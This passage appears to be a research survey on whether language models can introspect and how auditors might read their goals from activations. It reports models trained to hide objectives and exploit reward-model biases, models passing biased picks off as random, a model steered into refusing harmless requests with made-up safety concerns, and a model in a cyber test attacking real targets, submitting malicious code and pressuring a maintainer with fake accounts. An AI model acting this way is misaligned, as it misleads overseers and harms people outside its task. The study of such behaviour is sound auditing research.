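Language models learn from text in which countless people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing self-descriptions without examining anything. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a description must meet to count as introspection:

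- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: it depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- *Internality*: this influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output. A model may reread its strange answers and conclude that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules, but any reader could conclude the same.
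- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has registered that it is in the state, and its description comes from this.

An example shows why Lindsey added the last condition. Suppose researchers stimulate a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the stimulation favours that word. The sentence is true, but the model completed it without first recognising anything about itself. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

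*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds the requirement that a test's right answers must be impossible to work out from the input alone. The paper re-examines an experiment in which a model read short descriptions of actions, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and had to predict the labels of new descriptions. A simple classifier that saw only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted some of these labels as well as the model did. Other labels came from a probe that detected unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on scrambled answers, its labels no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the score from always giving the more common label, so the model had probably been classifying the text in the original experiment.

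They also require something close to Lindsey's fourth condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length could be very reliable without representing those activations as its own. The condition matters for whether models have self-awareness, but an auditor could often do without it, because a report can be trustworthy if it depends on the state it describes, as a fuel gauge's reading depends on the fuel in the tank.

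### Concept injection

Lindsey's main method, *concept injection*, uses steering to test self-reports. The researcher finds a vector v for a concept by comparing the model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the text is in capitals, and adds it to the activations h at one layer while the model answers a question:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The text in front of the model does not change, so it offers no clue.

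Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. When the injection used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported it and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. The successful answers often mentioned the injection immediately, before it could have affected any text the model could read back. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented other details in these answers, such as that the thought was "overly intense".

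Researchers have since repeated the experiment on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 on the smaller Gemma3-27B. For the two larger models, the table gives each rate at the layer where it was highest.

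| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any yes-or-no question. Lederman and Mahowald found some evidence of this bias. In one setting, Qwen claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At some layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At other layers, it reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers, so a bias towards yes does not explain the whole effect.

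In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could locate a change in their own activations. The researchers showed each model ten labelled words and injected a concept vector into the activations for one of them. The model had to name that word or answer "none". Guessing among the ten would be right 10 percent of the time. Gemma-3-12B averaged 66 percent, Qwen3-4B 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 44 percent, though only on the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models did badly when the concept's name appeared in the text without an injection, and also when the injected vector was random but equally large, so they were not responding to the words or the size of the disturbance alone.

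### Why a model may deny what it has detected

The last row of the table shows that a model can fail to report something it is able to detect. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals depend partly on a direction in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma, it detected nearly six times as many injections. They suspect that the same training teaches models to deny having thoughts. They also found that adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no real increase in false alarms.

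Researchers traced the denials to a group of "gate" features inside the network that produce a default answer of "no". An injection activates other features that switch the gates off. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one, so its claims would have been useless to an auditor. A model learned to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it on examples of good answers alone.

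Zou and colleagues also found that different attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, play different roles. One small group affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When they restored the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the position.

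In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made a model much more likely to report injected concepts by changing only its prompt. The model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, normally denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the end of the network. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

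An auditor therefore can't treat a sincere-sounding "no" as evidence that the model lacks the information. The answer isn't evidence of deceit either, because these models would deny a harmless thought about bread as readily as a dangerous one.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald think that the models they tested detect injections without recognising the concepts. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong answers should have been related to the injected ones, as "river" might be for "ocean". Instead, the wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

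Naming the right concept may not require recognition either, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to say "bread". Three further experiments support this explanation:

- When the researchers placed the injected concept's name in the model's earlier reply, correct naming improved much more than detection. At the layer with the largest gain, Qwen's correct answers rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent.
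- When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, as if the steering needed time to win out.

The evidence is mixed. With the helpful document, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to say it.

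Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. They added a "gaslight" condition, which used the prompt to push a model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open models often mistook this for an injection, even after the difference was explained to them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has tampered with their activations. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an unusual internal state still counts as introspection if the report depends on that state by an internal route. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "introspection", and Zou and colleagues are right on the broad definition used here.

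A mechanism that responds to unusual internal states makes little difference for reports about values, because such reports have to say what the value is. An auditor already assumes that the system has goals, so a warning that some unspecified goal is present would hardly help. A goal that training has built into the weights may also be present in every conversation, in which case the mechanism would not respond to it, however harmful it was.

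If models fill gaps in their self-knowledge with the most typical answer, as the apples suggest, a model that could not read its own goals might say that it wanted to be helpful, because people expect that of an assistant. It would give that answer whether or not it was true. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices, but they add that models might know their preferences through a different mechanism from the one that detects injections.

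### Reporting a learned preference

The first experiments on goals were more encouraging. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals* (2024), fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples that showed a policy, such as choosing risky options, but never described it. When asked, the models could say that they took risks. They could also report different policies for different personas, and policies that applied only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

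More recently, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, had models reason through ethical dilemmas several times to establish which choice each one tended to make. They then asked the models to predict these choices without reasoning. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Since all the models read the same dilemma, the input alone does not explain the difference. The models might still have made their predictions by quickly working through the decision, without using any stored record of their values.

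Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied when such reports become accurate. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of object. Gregor Samsa, for example, might be choosing a washing machine, with one weight for noise, another for price, and so on for five attributes. If pᵢ is the weight for attribute i, the character's utility for an object x is

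U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so prices and decibels can be compared. The researchers fine-tuned a model to choose whichever of two objects had the higher utility for the character. They never showed it the weights or trained it to describe them.

They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. Random preferences matter because of the objection from Singh and colleagues. Most people want a quiet washing machine, so a model could describe ordinary preferences correctly using common sense. Untrained models did score better than chance, probably for this reason. A model can't infer a random preference, such as Gregor Samsa's liking for noise, from the question.

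Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it learned to report accurately:

| Stage of training | Match between choices and target preferences | Match between choices and self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. At step 1,000, the model was acting on preferences that it mostly could not state. It was probably not lying, because it had not been rewarded for hiding an imaginary customer's preferences about washing machines. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting their preferences. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

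The change seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. By step 3,000, the relevant information had moved five or six layers earlier, perhaps to a point where the parts of the network that put things into words could use it. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its reports were much more accurate than when all the layers were trained.

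This led to a way of recognising grounded reports from a model's internals. Atkinson and colleagues studied 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its self-reports, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choices and self-reports both relied most on layer 38, whereas in the inaccurate ones the choices relied most on layer 49.

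This test is appealing because nobody has to read the report or know whether it is true. It checks only for a shared cause, which Lindsey's grounding condition requires. But the two groups' scores overlap, so researchers can't yet use the test to judge an individual model, and a low score is little evidence against a report. A model could also be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, one that reports accurately through an unrelated process.

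The preferences in the experiment belonged to fictional characters, and each was a simple sum of five parts. An AI system's own values are unlikely to be so simple, and in most cases nobody knows in advance what they are. Still, the experiment shows that a network can act on a preference without being able to report it, and that further training on the same choices can close most of the gap between its reports and its choices.

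### Introspection adapters

Developers could instead train models to report on themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly 700 model versions, most of them based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. The behaviours fell into eight categories, including odd habits, hidden triggers, harmful and harmless role-play, and deliberately poor performance on tests. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, which they could add to each version to make it describe its own behaviour.

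Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. The models' developers had trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with the adapter and ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. A far smaller adapter, or even a single added vector, also worked fairly well. This suggests that the models already had the information in a usable form, and that the adapter mostly helped them report it.

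The adapters can also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing the goal behind them. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. With the adapter, it disclosed 16 of its 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned the goal of getting high scores. As with the coin in the video game, a list of behaviours can fit several goals, and an auditor would have to infer the right one.

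Adapters are weaker still at reporting behaviour that the model already had when researchers trained the adapter. Such behaviour came up in 8 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the researchers added it afterwards. On models without any implanted behaviour, adapters often falsely report behaviours from their own training examples.

Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is strictly introspection. An adapter is in some ways closer to a probe that answers in English, because researchers train it on examples with known answers and attach it to the model they want to examine. If its reports are accurate, they show that the information was inside the model, but the unmodified model may still be unable or unwilling to report it.

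### When report and conduct part

A false self-report is a lie only if the system has access to the correct information and gives a different answer in order to mislead. In other cases, the information may never have reached the part of the network that produces reports, or training may have taught the model to answer "no" whatever it detects, and sometimes the model has no goal to report.

Anthropic researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers thought it very unlikely that training had produced this goal. The model was probably playing the part of a scheming AI from stories in its training data. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?*, a post on LessWrong, repeated the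 test 100 times with each of two models, and paperclips made up 13 percent of the goals for Opus 4 and 18 percent for Opus 4.5. Other goals included turning things into cheese, taking over the world, and finding a girlfriend.

Such varied answers are poor evidence of a stable goal, and the opening words already implied that the model had one. Opus 4.5 retracted its statement 58 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Opus 4, and sometimes remarked, correctly, that someone had inserted the earlier thought. Lindsey had found that Claude models can recognise such insertions from their earlier activations. When Lindsey forced the word "bread" into a reply, the model described it as an accident, but when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model described the word as intentional. A model's report of what it intended can therefore be based on its internal states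 and still be wrong about where those states came from.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate during its reasoning from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and repeatedly described it as honest. A Qwen model openly reasoned that it should aim for the good cause.

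Betley and colleagues call such an influence *covert* if a user who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased. This definition depends only on the effect on the user. Claude may have been trying to mislead, or it may have been as unaware of the influence as the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had affected them. Its written reasoning doesn't show which is true, because it contains the same denials.

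In another test, models first said which leisure activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, a user asked them to choose between two activities at random. Several models picked their preferred activity more often than the other, but presented the choice as random. These models could report the preference when asked, so they had at least some access to it. In some cases, their reasoning showed them choosing the favourite on purpose before they told the user that the pick was random. This is much better evidence of lying than the giraffe estimates, though it concerns a small matter.

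In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test allowed internet access, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

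In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. While attacking, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less strongly.

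The model's mistaken belief about who was real may have been more of an excuse than a cause of what it did, because its grounds for the belief were poor and it could recognise the harm when asked. This weakens the interpretation that it opposed harming real people and only made a factual mistake. There is little sign that the model lied when asked directly, since its answer counted against its own conduct. The most likely explanation is that the judgement it gave when asked had little influence on its actions in the middle of a long task. An auditor who had only asked the question would therefore have been wrongly reassured, even though the answer was sincere.

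### Why these tests leave step 2 untouched

All this evidence bears on the first-person half of self-transparency, the claim that an agent can tell what it values. Qwen3-32B at step 1,000 is a counterexample if a trained tendency to choose counts as a preference. The third-person half, the claim that others can tell what an agent values, is if anything better supported, because researchers, including Rubin and colleagues, repeatedly found information inside a network that the model had not reported.

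None of these tests addresses step 2, which concerns how content depends on the environment. To test whether reports follow internal states, researchers change the states and keep everything outside the model as constant as they can. Zou and colleagues, for example, used the same text in every trial. Testing step 2 would require keeping the internal states the same and changing the world around the model. The model's reports could not reveal any effect of that change, because identical states produce identical reports.

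Suppose a shop uses the model that chooses washing machines for Gregor Samsa, who dislikes noise. The model reports a weight of −80 for noise, and its choices fit that weight exactly. A second shop installs a copy, but the noise column in its database mistakenly contains quietness ratings. Higher numbers there mean quieter machines, so the copy picks the loudest ones. If both copies receive the same figures, they still make the same choices and give the same report, so every test in this section would rate the two reports as equally accurate.

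## What probes for goals and preferences have found

An auditor who doesn't trust a model's account of itself can try to read its goals from its activations. As Chalmers pointed out, this requires finding the system's attitude to a proposition, as well as the proposition and the concepts in it. A system that combines the concepts *kill* and *humans* might want humans to be killed, fear it, expect it or be summarising a crime novel, and only wanting it would make it a goal.

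### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Researchers have had the most success finding concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, researchers applied one with 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. Another was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature might reflect a habit, a concept or a goal of flattering the user.

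Whole propositions are harder to find, but researchers have recovered some in simple settings. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to recognise names, another to recognise countries and a third to match them up. Together, the probes let them read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the model's activations. These probes recover a model's beliefs rather than its goals or preferences.

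To train a probe for goals, researchers need examples from a model whose goals they already know. They infer the goals from the model's choices, state a goal in the prompt, or train a goal into the model. Any mistakes in these goal labels carry over to the probe.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and chose the values that best fitted the model's choices using the formula

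P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. If μ(x) is 1 higher than μ(y) and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. The largest models had less than a 1 percent chance of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of their rankings were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

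Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models, where their predictions came close to the utilities calculated from the choices. As with any probe, this accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose.

One of their experiments tested whether models value things as means to an end. They described situations that could lead to a good or a bad outcome, each with a given probability, and checked whether a model's utilities for the situations matched the value of the outcomes it could expect. The match was closer in larger models and disappeared when they substituted unrealistic probabilities. This suggests that larger models value some things for what they lead to, so a high utility doesn't show that a model values something for its own sake.

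### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues calculated utilities in the same way, but their models had to carry out whichever task they chose. The tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left an entire topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

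If a model tends to like maths, a probe might predict its preferences just by recognising that a task is a maths problem. To test this, the researchers trained a similar probe on a separate network that represents what a text says, and it did worse, especially on new topics. But an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that Gemma's activations from before it was trained as an assistant also predicted the finished model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.63. A model at that stage hardly has preferences about which tasks to do, so some of the signal probably comes from what the task descriptions say.

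A better test is to keep the task fixed and change the preference. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose or fell with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). The scores also followed the choices when two preferences conflicted, such as when a model that loved maths and hated cheese considered a maths problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give a character either an interest in something or a dislike of it. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's score usually changed most for the one that matched the interest.

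**The evil persona.** The hardest test used a character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. His preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. But the Assistant's probe predicted his preferences with a correlation of 0.24. That is positive but weak, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in his utilities. The earlier write-up, which used a slightly different set-up, had found a correlation of −0.16 for the same character.

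The researchers also compared the probe's scores for replies that carried out harmful or harmless requests. In Gemma's default persona, the harmful replies scored 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones. When Gemma played Kross, they scored 1.2 points higher. The probe on the separate text network still rated harmful replies lower, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

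**Steering.** Adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other made Gemma choose a given task about 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, depending on the direction of the steering. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The vector from the Assistant's probe also shifted the choices of six other personas, moving their average rate of choosing a given task from about 5 to 95 percent.

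The vector affects more than how Gemma ranks tasks. When the researchers steered the whole conversation instead of a particular task, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 percent. Steering the opposite way made it refuse harmless requests, citing safety concerns it had made up. With strong positive steering, it sometimes turned work down as beneath it, and in one case it rated its willingness to help at 12 out of 10.

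### A value, or whatever the speaker favours?

The preference vector in a language model might represent whatever the speaking character would favour, much as an actor playing a villain has to keep track of what the villain would enjoy without enjoying it.

Gilg and colleagues consider a related objection, that the vector simply makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If so, positive steering should always push Kross towards harmful tasks, but he chose whichever task they had added the vector to, even a helpful one. This is good evidence against a general push to obey the prompt. It is still compatible with the vector meaning "this suits the character who is speaking", because adding that signal to a helpful task would also make Kross choose the task.

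The study also tested whether a single agent was behind all the characters. If there were one with the Assistant's preferences, probes trained on other personas should have made predictions biased towards those preferences. Instead, their predictions were biased towards the persona they had been trained on, and the Assistant had no special influence. This is evidence against an agent with the Assistant's preferences, but there could still be one with different preferences or no preferences.

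If only the characters a language model plays have preferences, then saying that the model values something may just mean that the current speaker favours it. The vector would have the same role in every character, just as two copies of a model can both have the goal of serving their operator but work for different people. An auditor would then need to know which character was speaking to interpret the score.

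It is also unclear how widely characters share the vector. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character in its weights as well as in a prompt. The Assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. In a smaller Llama model, however, a probe from the ordinary version carried over to fine-tuned characters, including one trained to give subtly malicious advice. The experiments differed in model, character and training, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results. The failure in Qwen matters to auditors because they worry most about goals that training has built in.

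The causal evidence has gaps too. In a small trial, steering shifted Qwen's choices only about a fifteenth as much as Gemma's, even though the probe was more accurate in Qwen. When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 percent of its choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more of them. Steering along the direction can therefore control Gemma's choices, but the model can make nearly all the same choices without it. Gilg and colleagues think the model probably spreads the information over many directions. After removing the original direction, they could train a new probe that worked nearly as well on familiar topics, though not on new ones.

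A further experiment shows that some of the activity behind a choice isn't evaluative. The researchers copied activations from the end of one prompt into another prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This usually reversed the choice. When the second prompt contained unrelated tasks, the choice still changed about 31 percent of the time. Those activations seem to store the position of the chosen task as well as which task it is, so an auditor could mistake information about position for a preference.

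### Do measured preferences affect performance?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They calculated the utilities that seven models assigned to outcomes such as saving the lives of people from a particular country. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

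The promised outcome made almost no difference, but other changes to the prompt did. In the table, 50 percent means no effect.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, instead of no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

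The models could evidently do better work when prompted to, so they weren't already at their limit. They may not have believed the sponsor existed. They did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, so they didn't ignore the promise completely, but their training may have taught them to react to harmful wording whether or not they believed it. They might also have preferences without working harder for them, just as a surgeon might prefer to save a friend over a stranger but operate equally carefully on both.

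Models' preferences seem to affect their later behaviour more when that behaviour is itself a choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five models gave donation advice in line with their preferences and refused more often to recommend donations to organisations or other entities they liked less. On a question-answering test, two of the models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Preferences had no detectable effect on complex tasks in which the models acted as agents.

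Betley and colleagues did find that, in an agent's task, how long models kept trying to complete a donation depended on who would receive it. They had to stop 106 of 850 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro after 300 turns, mostly in the conditions where the model was most persistent. This result may differ from the others because deciding whether to try again is a choice in a way that the quality of a translation isn't.

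A probe's results also depend on how the preferences used to train it were measured. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from models' one-off decisions with those estimated from their play in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. Probes trained on the two sets of estimates would therefore give different answers, even if each predicted its own set perfectly.

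### A goal on a map

Researchers can state a goal in the prompt instead of inferring it from the model's choices. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid of walls and open squares to a square marked as the goal. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. They then trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations.

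On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a probe with a small neural network correctly identified about 76 percent of the squares, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe. The recovered map was blurry, but even on the largest grids, its best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares from the true position. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were the best available on the recovered map. Of the model's bad moves on the real grid, 58 percent would have been good ones on the recovered map.

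Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. That may be right, but some of the matches could be chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The share of bad moves the map could explain was highest on the more open grids and lowest in mazes.

The map shows where the goal square is, but not whether the model wants to reach it. A model told to avoid that square might represent its location just as clearly. Plans are closer to an attitude like wanting, and the researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves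 right in about 7 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. In preliminary tests, altering the activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered all layers at once, so there is little evidence yet that the model relies on the particular states they decoded.

A stated goal may not be the only one affecting a model's behaviour. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the model still collected the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe trained only on the location of the stated goal would not have revealed this tendency.

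### Finding a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers trained an objective into a model and four teams tried to discover it. The first group began by training the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents describing 52 invented biases of the reward models that score answers in training. One bias was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate, even when the dish was an omelette. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned to seek high scores in general and not just 47 habits. Finally, the group trained it to conceal its reasons.

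Three of the four teams found the model's objective. They questioned the model, wrote the start of its answers to draw out information it would otherwise withhold, and used sparse autoencoders to search its internal features. The key step was finding the training documents about reward models. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until they found one linked to the documents. The researchers later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well, so the success may not have depended on reading the model's internal states.

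The chocolate example is better evidence that it helps to examine a model's internal states. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe only produced more recipes. But the researchers found features about reward-model biases that were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, which the recipe alone would not have revealed.

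Even so, the teams succeeded by using the model's history as well as its internal state. The documents explained why features about biases should lead to chocolate, and what else the model was likely to do. An auditor of a real system may not find a small set of documents that explains its goal so clearly, and Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one exercise with four teams.

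### The case against goal probes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a probe could find goals. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so there may be no common pattern to detect. Goals are also hard to separate from one another. For example, a probe would have to distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin.

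Rajcic and Søgaard also make an externalist argument. In their example, a mouse learns to search a maze for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. They argue that the mouse is directed towards cheese, although nothing inside it fully represents cheese, because the environment partly defines the goal.

This example is weaker evidence against probes than it seems. Suppose an auditor finds the representation of something yellow and concludes that the mouse seeks yellow things. If a goal's content depends on training history, the auditor has misdescribed the goal. But the auditor can predict that the mouse will run to a bar of yellow soap, while someone who knows only that it learned to find cheese might not. The probe can't show that yellow things in this maze are usually cheese, so the auditor has to look at the maze to learn that.

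Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports. The weights must contain information about what a network does, because running it on points from both tasks shows which it sorts correctly. If it sorts both equally well, its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two supposed goals either, and the classifiers' failure is unsurprising. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier could explain the failure, although they think the similar results from both types suggest a deeper reason.

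Raw weights are hard to compare across networks for a more ordinary reason. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Networks that start training from different random weights generally end up with different orders, so the same position in the list can have a different role in each network.

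A probe on the activations of a single network doesn't have this problem, because the activations are in the same order for every input. Gilg and colleagues could therefore fit a probe to thousands of tasks and apply it to new ones in the same model. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment on weights doesn't directly test the method they criticise, because that method, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, also used activations.

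The experiment supports caution about moving a probe from one network to another. The fine-tuned sadist is a milder case of the same problem, because the two networks were versions of one model, but the probe still failed to transfer. To train another probe, an auditor would need new evidence of the new version's preferences, either from how that version behaves or from how its developers trained it.

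## How a probe's reading can change meaning with context

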